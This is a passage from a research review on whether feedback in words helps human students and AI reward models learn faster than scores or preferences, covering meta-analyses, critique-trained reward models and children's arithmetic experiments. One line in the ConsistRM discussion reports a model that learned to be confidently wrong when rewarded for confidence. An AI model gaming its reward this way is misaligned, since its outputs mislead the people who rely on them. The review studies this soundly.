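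The larger meta-analysis, which put the average effect of self-explanation prompts at 0.55, found a similar pattern. The average was 0.72 in studies where the prompted learners took longer and 0.41 in studies where the times were similar. That difference was not significant either, and most studies didn't report times for each group. If the difference is real, it suggests that extra time accounts for a little under half of the 0.72 effect.

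Individual results vary far more than these averages do. Among the mathematics studies with comparable times, effects ranged from −0.77 to 1.17. Three of the four largest effects came from experiments that first trained people to explain, so what students do with the time seems to matter more than whether they are prompted to explain.

The objection about time largely doesn't apply to worked examples, because studying them usually takes less time than solving problems. In the chemistry lessons described earlier, students with worked examples did as well as tutored students in less than a third of the time.

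### Weak comparison groups and missing results

A comparison group can also lack good teaching. Self-explanation looks about twice as effective when the comparison students get no extra explanation as when they get one from a teacher. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues report that, in the few mathematics studies that compared the two directly, students learned about as much from reading an explanation as from producing their own, which can take considerably longer. This weakens the case for self-explanation but not for language, since both groups learned from explanations in words.

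A more general problem is that studies that find no benefit are less likely to be published, which inflates the average effect in published studies. Ropovik, Adamkovic and Greger (2021), in *Neglect of publication bias compromises meta-analyses of educational research*, examined every meta-analysis from the previous five years in two leading review journals. Most did not adjust for this bias. Those that did mostly used poorly justified methods and rarely based their conclusions on the corrected figures.

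The paper that reports the average of 0.55 also tests for this bias. It would take 274 missing studies with no effect to bring the average below 0.1, according to that test. The benefit is therefore unlikely to be an illusion, but the test doesn't show how large it would be with the missing studies included. The bias seems to be severe in research on AI tools for students, a neighbouring field that includes automated feedback. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* finds strong evidence of it in 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses.

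Selective reporting also affects comparisons between types of teaching. *From RAMSing to Rigor* (Bicakci, Heller and colleagues, 2026) examined 89 meta-analyses in science and mathematics education, with 1,786 results about moderators, the features of studies that might go with larger or smaller effects. It estimates that non-significant results were only 40% as visible as the results that selection favoured most. Much of the evidence that detailed feedback works better than simple feedback comes from moderator comparisons. If researchers tend to leave out comparisons that found no significant difference, the type of feedback will look more important than it is.

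### A stronger teacher

When a strong language model writes critiques for a weaker one, the critiques also reveal the strong model's own judgments. For the algebra pair, a critique shows that the strong model prefers A. The gain may therefore come from distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. A reward model might learn just as much from the strong model's verdicts alone, given on a larger number of pairs.

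Researchers can test this by giving one reward model a teacher's critiques and another only that teacher's verdicts or scores. Ye and Benton did so with an expert's scores, but their scalar model also couldn't reason in writing. Researchers can also remove the stronger teacher and let the learner write its own critiques. When Zhang and colleagues did this, Qwen3-8B improved on ordinary GRPO almost as much with its own critiques as with another model's. The other model's knowledge therefore explains very little of that gain, though the extra attempts may explain some of it. But Qwen3-8B was a policy learning mathematics, where a reward system can check the final answer. A reward model that learns human tastes has no such check, and it can't find out what people like from its own critiques.

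### More computing before the verdict

Writing a critique takes more computing than producing a scalar reward, because each token requires another pass through the model. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) calls the added computing substantial and warns that long reasoning can also lead a model to overthink.

A fair comparison would let the scalar model use the same amount of computing, for instance by being larger. Computing per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If a pair of answers takes up 1,000 tokens and the critique another 1,000, a generative model with 32 billion parameters uses about as much computing as a scalar model with 64 billion. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, RM-NLHF with 32 billion parameters was about one point more accurate than a scalar model with 70 billion. RM-R1, which also has 32 billion parameters and whose reinforcement learning rewarded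 only correct verdicts, was about one point less accurate than the scalar model. So at very roughly equal computing, writing a critique gave RM-NLHF a small advantage and RM-R1 none. Longer critiques would make the comparison less favourable to both, and differences in training data could easily account for gaps of this size.

However, extra computing doesn't always help. In the experiments of *Think Twice* (2025), the same 70-billion-parameter scalar model averaged 78.8 on three tests, slightly above the 77.7 of GPT-4o acting as a judge. JudgeLRM-7B, a small model that reasons before judging, averaged only 64.3, below even the weaker scalar models. RM-R1 and similar models outscored the scalar models only above 14 billion parameters. Extra tokens apparently help only if the model is capable enough to write something useful.

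*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) makes a closer comparison between a scalar and a generative reward model. Both started from the same Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and used the same written reasoning when judging. The scalar model predicted preferences more accurately. Written reasoning can therefore help a model that gives its verdict as a number, so the usefulness of reasoning does not come from how the model expresses its verdict.

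The same paper introduces LatentRM, which trains one part to write reasoning and another to score answers. The reasoning part learns to write what best helps the scoring part predict the preference label. LatentRM was more accurate than scalar, generative and combined reward models on a range of tests. This partly supports the sceptical view, because a model can learn to reason usefully from preference labels without a teacher's comment on each pair.

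A shuffled-explanation control would test whether the content of a critique matters, which giving two models equal numbers of tokens would not. Each pair would get a critique written for a different pair, so the length, style and author would stay the same but the critique would no longer be relevant. If accuracy rose just as much as with matching critiques, the gain would have to come from the extra computing or from practice on well-written text.

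In a related test, Zhang and colleagues reversed the conclusions of the critiques, which made performance worse. But unlike a shuffled critique, which is only irrelevant, a reversed one is misleading, so the result is clearer evidence that bad content harms than that good content helps. Their comparison between a step-by-step critique and the bare word "incorrect" is better evidence of a benefit. The policy got another try in both cases, and the full critique still led to scores more than two points higher on both models, although it also gave the policy more text to process.

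### Comments at test time

A reward model that receives critiques at test time may judge better without having learned any faster. Suppose a model trained and tested without critiques is right 70% of the time, and one trained and tested with them is right 76% of the time. To find the cause, researchers should also test the first model with critiques. If it reaches 76% too, the gain came from having critiques at test time, not from training with them.

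This confound affects the factor of 18 that Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues found, since their models had critiques in both phases. It doesn't affect the main results of Zhang and colleagues, whose policies answered the test questions without critiques, or Ye and Benton's reward models, which judged new stories without the expert's comments. It also doesn't affect RM-NLHF, which wrote its own critiques. RM-NLHF's lead of 1.9 points over the verdict-only model is small, but computing or help during the test is unlikely to explain it, because the verdict-only model also wrote its own critiques.

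### Counting by the teacher's effort

Sample efficiency does not include the time it takes to write comments. If comments reduce the number of pairs needed by a factor of 18, they save time as long as writing one takes less time than labeling 17 more pairs. For a person who labels a pair in 30 seconds, that allows up to eight and a half minutes per comment. If the advantage has fallen to a factor of two, the limit is 30 seconds, and once the advantage has disappeared, any time spent on comments is wasted. If a reward model also needs comments when it is used, the extra effort recurs with every judgment.

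Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, measured people's time. Ten people taught a robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan on the stove. A person giving ordinary preferences watched two attempts and chose the better one, while a person giving comments watched one attempt and typed a remark such as "move farther from the stove".

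The program turns each attempt and each remark into a list of numbers. It first learns to choose these numbers so that adding those for "move faster" to those for an attempt gives roughly the numbers for a faster attempt. Each remark therefore defines an imaginary improved attempt, and the program uses the Bradley–Terry model to train the reward model to score it above the real one. The program also assumes that people mention the change they care about most, so it trains the reward model to score this improved attempt above those that other remarks would have produced, which gives several comparisons from a single remark.

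Each of the ten people gave feedback 20 times with comments and 20 times with comparisons. They took 11.3% less time per query with comments, including the typing, and scored that method 23.9% higher on average in the survey. They also rated the robot's learned behaviour significantly higher with comments over the whole session. Nine people called comments time-efficient, and only one called comparisons time-efficient. But eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for comments.

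The gain therefore holds when the researchers count the users' minutes, at least in this small study. Part of the time saving probably comes from watching one attempt instead of two, which would matter less for short attempts. The count also omits the time Yang and colleagues spent before the study collecting 321 robot attempts and 496 sentences to teach the program what remarks mean. The program can't reliably interpret comments about objects missing from those data.

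### Free text turned into labels

*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) needed no such training, because it used GPT-4o to interpret the comments. In the main experiment, 26 people guided a program through a grid with furniture in it, along a path that only the people could see. After each attempt, a person wrote a comment, and GPT-4o turned it into labels for individual squares. For instance, "go above the clock" became a positive label for the square above the clock. The reward model used the labels to update its estimate of whether each square was on the path.

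| Feedback, given four times | Runs that ended with the exact path |
|---|---|
| Choice between two attempts | 0% |
| General verdict in words, such as "It is terrible" | 0% |
| Free comments without writing instructions | 0% |
| Free comments with writing instructions | 25.5% |

The instructions told people to describe squares by step number or nearby furniture, and not to mention the hidden path or earlier attempts. One person who didn't get these instructions wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", which was useless to a program that had no access to either. Comments written with the instructions led to significantly fewer errors than choices between attempts, while comments written without them did about as well as choices.

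Neither longer comments nor a better interpreter can explain the difference, because the comments averaged 17.3 words with instructions and 17.5 without, and GPT-4o interpreted both kinds. GPT-4o didn't know the hidden path, so it couldn't have supplied the answer. The interpreter's skill still mattered, because when the researchers gave the same comments to two newer models, GPT-4.5 and Sonar-reasoning, the remaining error was 23% and 30% lower.

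Martín-Urcelay and colleagues measured feedback by the number of interactions rather than the time they took. At 40 words a minute, a 17-word comment takes about 26 seconds to type. If a person can choose between two paths in eight or nine seconds, a fair comparison would be four comments against about twelve choices, and the advantage of comments might be smaller. The saving could be greater in harder tasks. When the program had to make an orange X on one face of a Rubik's Cube, it succeeded after ten comments, while ten choices brought no meaningful improvement.

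### What is left under equal conditions

The sceptical view has the most support on self-explanation, because the average gain shrinks when study time is equal, and in some experiments it disappears. The view is weaker on worked examples, which save time. For models, critiques with specific content still help in some experiments without a stronger teacher or comments at test time, but often by only about two points. The control for computing is the least reliable of these, because the comparison is rough and its models also differed in other ways.

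The grid experiment also shows that detailed feedback can work without words. When the program received a correct label for every square it had visited, it found the exact path in 25.0% of runs, almost the same as with instructed comments. After one round, the comments did better because people could point to squares that the program hadn't tried. After four rounds, the labels led to slightly fewer errors than the comments, but the difference was not significant. In this case the gain came from information about particular squares, which people could conveniently provide through language.

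## How far the gain depends on the quality of the feedback

In the grid experiment, people wrote comments of about the same length with and without instructions, but only the comments written with instructions helped the program. The gain therefore depends on what a comment contains and whether the learner can use it, as well as on the feedback being in words.

### Four ways a comment can fail

A comment can be incorrect, vague, beside the point or impossible for the learner to act on. If the algebra student's mistake is in step three, "step two is wrong" is specific but false. "There's a mistake somewhere" is true but vague. "The equals signs don't line up" may be true and specific, but it misses the main mistake. "You used the wrong additive inverse in step three" doesn't help a student who doesn't know what an additive inverse is.

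A reward model's critiques can have the same faults. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two answers console a friend who has lost their job. The model's critique is that the phrase "I'm so sorry to hear" sounds too sombre, while the human's is that the other answer dismisses the friend's feelings. The model's point is defensible but minor. *R-Align* (2026), a training method for generative reward models, rejects critiques of style when the deciding fault is, for example, a calculation error. Even so, its 8-billion-parameter model missed the deciding fault in 22% to 35% of its correct verdicts, depending on the test.

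It is hard to tell from a critique alone whether a learner can act on it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes three ways to reward a model for writing critiques. A judge can rate the critique by itself, for qualities such as specificity and faithfulness. The judge can instead ignore the critique and check whether the revised answer is better than the original, but a second attempt may succeed without any help. Or the judge can use the critique and both answers to check whether the critique named a real weakness and the revision fixed it.

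### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations of the gain make different predictions about poor feedback.

| Explanation | If feedback is vague | If feedback is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Words carry more information | It helps little more than a score | It does harm by ruling out correct ideas |
| Comments save searching | Most of the search remains | The learner searches in the wrong place |
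| Learners explain to themselves | It can still help, since learners fill the gaps | It does little harm if later material exposes the error |
| Extra time, computing or a stronger teacher | It helps as much as specific feedback | It helps as much as correct feedback, unless it gives away a wrong verdict |

Wrong feedback should do less harm when the learner can check the result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues judged only 60% of their step-by-step critiques valid, but a reward system checked every new answer, so the policy could still learn from the attempts that succeeded. A reward model that learns human preferences can check its judgment only against the label, and a poor critique can still lead to the right label. The formal guarantee for learning from comments assumes that feedback is unbiased, so it offers little protection against a critic who keeps making the same mistake.

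### Six critics and three starting models

Ye and colleagues compared six language models as critics on the same 5,000 pairs of answers from chatbot conversations. One person labelled each pair, and in 87% of cases the preferred answer was only "slightly better". Each model wrote a short critique of every answer, covering its helpfulness and correctness. The models didn't see the competing answer or the label, so their critiques could contradict the human's choice.

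The researchers trained reward models from three existing models. Two were base models, Llama 2 7B and a 35-billion-parameter Command model, which had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The third, Command R, was the same Command base model after Cohere had trained it further, including on a large amount of preference data.

Each reward model received critiques from a single critic in both training and testing. The main test, RewardBench, has 2,985 pairs covering chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning. The accuracies below are averages of the paper's category scores, weighted by the number of pairs in each category.

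| Critic | Llama 2 7B | Command base | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 63% | 78% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 45% | 64% | 67% |
| Command R | 56% | 67% | 74% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 60% | 63% | 71% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 59% | 67% | 72% |
| Command R+ | 61% | 69% | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65% | 75% | 77% |

GPT-4 Turbo was the best critic for both base models. Ye and colleagues report that its critiques raised the average score by 16 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and 14 for the Command base model. The gains in the table are smaller, about 12 points for each. A different weighting of the categories may explain the difference.

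The weakest critic, Llama 2 7B Chat, lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 53% to 45%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 20% to 57%, but it fell in the other three categories. The same critic did not harm the larger base model. Training the smallest model was also sensitive to the learning rate, which the researchers had to tune separately for each critic, so unstable training may have contributed to the drop.

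Command R was most accurate without critiques. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques lowered its accuracy by about a point, and the other critics' critiques lowered it by 4 to 12 points. Command R+ was the second-best critic for both base models but the worst for Command R, so the effect of critiques can't depend only on the critic's quality. Ye and colleagues suggest that Command R had less to gain because it was already good at predicting preferences, but that doesn't explain why critiques made it less accurate.

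### Accuracy and coverage in the critiques

Ye and colleagues also scored the critiques themselves, using GPT-4's as the reference. Precision measured how accurate a critique's statements were, and recall measured how much of the reference it covered. Llama 2 7B Chat scored lowest on both, with a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.55. Command R+ had the highest precision, 0.77, and Mixtral the highest recall, 0.66.

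Reward models built on the two base models scored about 1 and 6 points higher with Command R+'s critiques than with Mixtral's, which hints that the precision of critiques matters more than their coverage. But Mixtral's critiques were as precise as Command R's and had better coverage, and the reward models that used them were more accurate when built on Llama 2 7B and less accurate when built on the Command model. Five critics are too few to separate the effects of precision and coverage. The Command critics also came from the same developer as one of the base models, and their style may have suited that model better.

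For preferences, it is often unclear which critique is correct. Three models critiqued an answer that listed uses for a paperclip. Command R+ described the ideas as creative. GPT-4 Turbo described them as unimaginative and suggested others, such as pressing a device's reset button. Llama 2 7B Chat also described them as uncreative but suggested no alternatives, so its critique lacked the concrete evidence that GPT-4 Turbo's gave.

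The researchers also tried a small number of human critiques early in the project. Accuracy was slightly higher than with GPT-4 Turbo's.

### How one critique came to be worth 40 pairs

The claim that one critique is worth 40 preference pairs comes from dividing 200,000 pairs without critiques by 5,000 pairs with them. Reward models built on the Command base model did better with the 5,000 pairs and GPT-4 Turbo critiques than with the 200,000 pairs alone, so 40 is a lower limit on this test.

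The ratio falls quickly as the critic gets weaker. It was 18 with critiques from Command R+ and about 12 with critiques from Command R or Llama 2 70B Chat. For a reward model that starts from Command R, the ratio would be below one, because adding critiques made that model less accurate.

The advantage of Command R+ critiques had faded by 200,000 pairs, except on harder categories such as trick questions. Ye and colleagues expect stronger critiques to keep their advantage, but they trained on the larger datasets only with Command R+ critiques. To test this, they would need to add GPT-4 Turbo critiques to all 200,000 pairs.

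The absolute scores are long out of date. The paper itself lists two reward models from October 2024 that scored above 85% in every category. Only the comparisons within the study still matter, and they measure only accuracy on test pairs, because the researchers didn't use the reward models to train policies.

### The critic without the reward model

If a reward model only copies its critic's opinions, it should be no better than the critic. To test this, Ye and colleagues had Command R+ score each test answer from 0 to 10 and counted how often the preferred answer got the higher score. They treated that rate as the upper limit on the accuracy of any model distilled from Command R+.

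| Judge | Chat | Trick questions | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+, score only | 55% | 28% | 67% | 7% |
| Command R+, critique and then score | 57% | 36% | 73% | 37% |
| Reward model from the Command base model, with Command R+ critiques | 31% | 71% | 62% | 81% |

The reward model did far better than its critic on reasoning and trick questions, but worse on chat and safety. Ye and colleagues conclude that critiques do more than transfer the critic's knowledge.

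But this baseline is weak. Command R+ got only 7% of the pairs right, when guessing would get half, because it often gave both answers the same score and the researchers counted ties as mistakes. A distilled model could learn from differences too small to show up in a score out of 10, so it could do better than 7%. The reward model had also trained on 5,000 human labels that Command R+ had not seen. A fairer test would give the reward model the same labels but replace each critique with Command R+'s numerical score.

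### Shuffled and reversed reasons

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, carried out a version of the shuffled-explanation control described earlier, but with policies instead of reward models. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They then added a term that trains the policy to predict a written reason r for each preference. The training minimises

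−log σ(m) − γ log π(r | x, y+ preferred to y−),

where m measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, π is the probability the policy gives to the reason, and γ sets how much the reasons count.

GPT-4o compared the trained policies' answers. When the researchers shuffled the reasons among the pairs, the resulting policy won less than 1% of comparisons with a policy trained on the original reasons, which won 99%. When they reversed the meaning of the reasons, the resulting policy won 10% and the policy trained on the original reasons won 87%. Fluent text about another pair clearly can't replace a relevant reason, which is strong evidence that the content matters.

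Such a heavy loss also suggests that training on shuffled reasons damaged the policy, since it was learning to write text unrelated to the question. The comparison with ordinary DPO is a better measure of what good reasons add, and there the policy trained with reasons eventually won a little over 60% of the time.

Unlike Ye and colleagues, Just and colleagues got similar results whichever of three small models wrote the reasons. A likely explanation is that the models were told which answer people preferred and only had to explain why. A weak model that has to judge an answer without being told this may judge wrongly, and its critique then conflicts with the label.

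### Whether specific reasons are better

More detail in feedback doesn't always help. Just and colleagues compared general reasons, such as that an answer is clearer or more concise, with detailed ones that refer to particular parts of the question and answer. Policies learned faster from the general reasons, though both kinds worked better than training without reasons.

The researchers suggest that general reasons recur across many pairs, so a policy can apply them more easily to new ones. This is consistent with their theoretical analysis, in which the upper bound on the difference between training and test error grows as a reason includes more information unrelated to the preference. Extra detail can therefore slow learning even when it is correct.

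General reasons may work best when people mainly prefer a certain style. On the same dataset, policies trained with reasons produced answers less than a fifth as long as those from policies trained with ordinary DPO. A policy could learn much of that change from a reason such as "more concise", but such a reason wouldn't help a reward model find a sign error.

A task in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) needs more specific reasons. A user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred answer B because answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, although B omitted the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. The larger model checked the length, noticed the missing name and gave three of the experts' four reasons. The smaller one gave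 none of them and instead praised B for its emojis and for stating that the advertisements were under 100 characters, without checking.

The researchers used this kind of matching to train reward models. Each model lists its reasons in order of importance, and training rewards it for putting those that match a human's near the top, as measured by average precision. This measure takes the share of reasons so far that match at each matching reason, adds these shares, and divides by the number of human reasons. If the human and the model each give three reasons and only the model's first two match, average precision is (1/1 + 2/2)/3, or 0.67. If only its last two match, it is (1/2 + 2/3)/3, or 0.39. The F1 score, which ignores order, is 0.67 in both cases.

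One way to train a reward model is to score how well its reasons match human reasons, using average precision, and multiply that score by 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A correct verdict with no matching reasons therefore receives no reward. Compared with training on the verdict alone, this method raised accuracy by 3 points on one test and 7 on another. The share of human reasons that the model found rose from 25% to 37%, whereas it fell during verdict-only training. Training a reward model to find the faults that people care about therefore seems to help it choose the better answer, as well as explain its choice.

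### Noisy judgments of critiques

Developers usually can't afford human critiques for every pair, so they rely on other models to judge whether a critique is good, and those judgments can also be wrong. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) reports that a model still improves somewhat when its critiques earn full reward for a correct verdict despite faulty steps. Removing some of this noise from the rewards improved both the model's critiques and its solutions to mathematics problems.

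*EnGRICH* shows that the quality of these judgments can determine whether human critiques help at all. Li and colleagues had human critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 preference pairs. The helper learned from those critiques to list key points, then listed them for the other pairs too. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests for a reward model built on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google.

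| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 67.4% |
| Full *EnGRICH* | 70.3% |
| Without the reward for covering key points | 68.2% |
| With a helper that stops learning once the reward model's training begins | 66.7% |

Without the reward for key points, the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques rose from 17% to 26%. Freezing the helper reduced accuracy the most, leaving the reward model slightly worse, by 0.7 points, than one trained on verdicts alone. The frozen helper had learned from good human critiques, but its key points apparently didn't fit the other 48,000 pairs well enough. Poor guidance can therefore cancel the benefit of good feedback.

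Good critiques also don't help every model that imitates them. When Li and colleagues trained models only to reproduce the human critiques, Gemma's average accuracy rose from 63.1% to 65.2%, but the smaller Qwen3-4B's fell from 62.9% to 61.4%. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* that training language models on written reasons sometimes lowers their performance, depending on the task's difficulty.

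Li and colleagues tested the full method on the same 60,000 pairs while raising the number with human critiques from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. Accuracy and the quality of the reward model's critiques both improved with each increase.

*EnGRICH* also produced a better policy. The researchers trained a policy against each Gemma reward model for 100 steps. The score on an instruction-following test was 84.8% before training, 83.7% after training with the verdict-only reward model, and 87.1% after training with *EnGRICH*.

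Some developers avoid human critiques and treat agreement among a model's own critiques as a sign of quality. In *ConsistRM* (2026), performance fell when critiques that differed from the others earned high rewards. It also fell when the reward depended on how confident the model was in its wording, because the model learned to be confidently wrong. Agreement is a safer signal than confidence, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the critiques share.

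### Feedback that turns attention to the self

Accurate feedback can still harm a student's performance. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996), the classic meta-analysis showing this, covered 131 studies with more than 12,000 participants, according to Wisniewski and colleagues. The average effect was 0.38, but about a third of the effects were negative.

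Chance probably explains only some of the negative effects. The average study had about 90 participants. If the true effect were 0.38 in every study, a study of that size with two equal groups would show a negative effect only about 4% of the time. Smaller studies would show one more often, but the true effect must also have varied widely, and some feedback probably made people perform worse.

Kluger and DeNisi attribute the variation to what people focus on after they receive feedback. People may focus on how to do the task, their motivation to do it, or broader concerns that include their view of themselves. Kluger and DeNisi predict that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves from the task to the self. For example, "Add 10 to both sides" keeps a student's attention on the equation, while "You're usually better than this", even if it's true, can lead the student to think about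 their ability or the teacher's opinion of them.

They tested the theory by checking which features of feedback went with larger or smaller effects across studies, and the results supported it. They still called it preliminary because features of the task also changed the effects in ways they couldn't fully explain. Later work by Hattie and Timperley fits the same pattern. Wisniewski and colleagues summarise that work as finding that praise and other comments about the person were the least effective kind of feedback, and that specific written comments worked better than grades.

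### Explanations that impressed only the AI judges

In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), Ai, Langer and colleagues tested whether highly rated explanations teach people. Participants learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing which point to test. The best test splits the possible fault locations in half. With eight possible locations, a four-four split gives one bit of information, while a one-seven split gives 0.54 bits.

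One group learned from examples alone. A second also got short explanations written by experts, and a third got longer ones generated by AI. To produce the AI explanations, a program worked out the strategy from examples, and language models then described it in plain English. All three groups then chose tests in new circuits and in two related problems, finding a clog in a system of water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

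The AI explanations gave no advantage over learning from examples alone, though AI judges had rated them more highly than the experts' explanations. The short expert explanations helped only the people who had done better at the start. AI judges also gave low ratings to explanations from earlier studies that had taught people.

The researchers think the AI explanations were too complex for the task. Earlier experiments found that an explanation can do harm when understanding it takes more effort than solving the problem unaided. Incorrect content doesn't seem to have been the problem. For one of the three lessons, several explanations the AI judges rated highly ignored the structure of the circuit, but the researchers spotted this error and chose an explanation without it. They describe their results as exploratory, so the results are better evidence that AI ratings can be misleading than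 that AI explanations don't work.

### AI feedback and human feedback

Students' results with AI feedback are often similar to those with human feedback. Kaliisa and colleagues (2025) compared the two and found no significant difference. That doesn't prove the two kinds of feedback are equally good, since a real difference can be too small or too variable to detect. AI models have also improved considerably since that study.

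How students use the AI may matter more. They probably learn more when it explains a mistake or sets practice problems than when it does the work for them. An assignment completed by AI can be correct, specific and relevant but leave the student nothing to work out. A worked example also gives a solution, but the student usually has to solve a similar problem afterwards.

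## How far the gain depends on what the learner already knows

The same accurate comment can be new to one learner, already known to another and incomprehensible to a third. Prior knowledge should therefore reduce the gain from feedback, because the learner has less left to learn, but it should also increase the gain, because a learner has to know enough to understand a comment and act on it.

Whether the gain peaks somewhere in the middle depends on how quickly the ability to use comments grows with knowledge. Suppose a learner solves a share a of the problems unaided, and comments let it solve a share u of the rest. The gain is then (1 − a) × u. If u is 0.6 for everyone, the gain falls steadily, from 60 percentage points for a complete novice to 6 for a learner who solves 90% unaided. If u equals a, the gain is a(1 − a), which peaks at 25 points for a learner who solves half. If u is b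 for a complete novice and rises in a straight line to 1 as a rises to 1, the gain peaks in the middle only if b is below one half.

In this calculation, feedback never does harm. Some students, however, learn less with help than without it.

### The expertise reversal effect

*The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviewed teaching methods designed to reduce the load on working memory. Methods that worked very well for inexperienced learners could stop working for more experienced ones, or even set them back. For example, novices learn more from a diagram with explanatory text written into it, but students who know the subject better learn more from the diagram alone.

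The usual explanation is that the guidance becomes redundant once a student has a schema for the problem. A novice doesn't have one yet, so the guidance substitutes for it. A more knowledgeable student still reads the guidance and has to reconcile it with what they know, which takes up working memory they could have used for learning. On this account, a full solution to 3(x − 4) + 2 = x + 6 could slow down a student who already has a reliable method of their own.

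A meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025) covers 176 effects from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a summary for teachers from Learning and the Brain. Students with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support (d = 0.505), which would put the average novice with high support at about the 69th percentile of novices with low support. Students with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with low support (d = 0.428), which would put the average knowledgeable student with low support at about the 67th percentile of those with high support.

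The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few studies covered primary schools. "Support" includes much more than feedback. The two averages compare only learners with low and high knowledge, so they can't show whether the benefit peaks in between.

Some studies find the opposite. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites research in which worked examples improved mathematical argumentation most for students with more prior knowledge. These students may have been better at picking out the relevant information and fitting it into what they knew.

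Prior knowledge also barely predicts how much people learn in general. *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, by Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, combined 8,776 effects and found an average correlation of only −0.059 between prior knowledge and normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a learner achieves. Individual results varied very widely, as one would expect if knowledge helps learning in some ways and hinders it in others. The average isn't specific to learning from feedback, however.

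### Children who had just learned a method

The best evidence on feedback itself comes from experiments with problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. *The Effects of Feedback During Exploration Depend on Prior Knowledge* (Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson, 2012) reports an experiment in which 95 children, aged about eight, solved 12 such problems before a short lesson on the equals sign. After each problem, some children were told whether their answer was right, some were told whether their method was right, and some got no feedback. The two kinds of feedback had similar effects, helping children who had scored low on an earlier test and harming those who had scored higher.

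The higher-scoring children may have differed in other ways, such as motivation. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson (2015), in *Feedback Both Helps and Hinders Learning*, therefore controlled what the children knew. They selected children who couldn't solve any such problems and taught a randomly chosen half a correct method, using four examples. The others spent the time on a different addition task. All the children then solved 12 problems, and half of each group heard whether each answer was right.

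| Children | Test score with feedback | Test score without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, lower prior knowledge | 33% | 20% |
| 2012, higher prior knowledge | 28% | 50% |
| 2015, not taught a method | 50% | 18% |
| 2015, taught a method | 62% | 81% |

Among the untaught children, 41% of those who got no feedback used the same wrong method on all nine of the harder practice problems, compared with none of those who got feedback. Being told that an answer was wrong was enough to make them try something else, and some of them found a correct method. The taught children already had a correct method, so trying something else was more likely to lead them to a wrong one.

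In a second experiment, Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson taught every child the method and gave feedback that included the correct answer. The children without feedback averaged 83% on the later test, compared with 78% and 71% in two groups that received feedback at different times. Both feedback groups were significantly less likely to get a perfect score. They also scored 41% and 40% on questions about concepts, compared with 53% for the children without feedback.

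The children whom feedback harmed had learned the method only minutes before, so prior knowledge can reverse the effect of feedback well before a learner masters the subject. However, these children were told only whether their answers were right or what the right answers were, with no explanation in words. A comment such as "your method is right, but check your addition" might not have harmed them.

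### Why feedback harmed the taught children

Redundancy is one possible reason, because the taught children already knew much of what was in the feedback. But they didn't rate the problems as harder when they received feedback, as they might have if it had overloaded them.

Feedback also led them to try a wider range of wrong methods. In the second experiment, children who heard the correct answer after each problem tried an average of 1.0 wrong methods, compared with 0.4 for those who got no feedback. The results probably weren't caused by children giving up on a right method after an addition slip made their answer wrong. Such mismatches occurred on only 6% of problems in the first experiment, and leaving out the children who had two or more didn't change the results.

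The third possibility is that feedback drew the children's attention to themselves. Fyfe's (2015) dissertation, *Is that correct?*, reports two more experiments with children who had all learned the method. Feedback again did harm in a classroom, but it helped when it came only from a computer, with the experimenter absent. The information was just as redundant on a screen, so redundancy alone can't explain the harm. The result fits Kluger and DeNisi's theory that feedback works less well when it turns attention to the self. Because software has no self-image to protect, the reversal in these experiments is a poor model for how feedback affects it.

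### Knowing too little to use a comment

In *Analyzing Adaptive Scaffolds that Help Students Develop Self-Regulated Learning Behaviors* (2022), students built maps of a topic with software that suggested ways to study. After one hint, the weaker group spent more time reading, but a measure of how their maps were changing fell from −0.07 before the hint to about −0.2 after it, and to −0.43 as they received more hints. According to the paper, these students followed the advice but did not become more effective readers. A different hint improved the same group's work, so weaker students could use some kinds of help.

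Language models can also fail to use good comments. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rounds of feedback on questions they had answered wrongly. GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, for some tests, a full solution, explained what was wrong without revealing the answer. For each test, the researchers also estimated a target accuracy, which an ideal model would reach by using all the feedback.

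Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and the models then levelled off below the target. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15–25% short. The most common cause of the remaining errors was that the model failed to use clear and accurate feedback.

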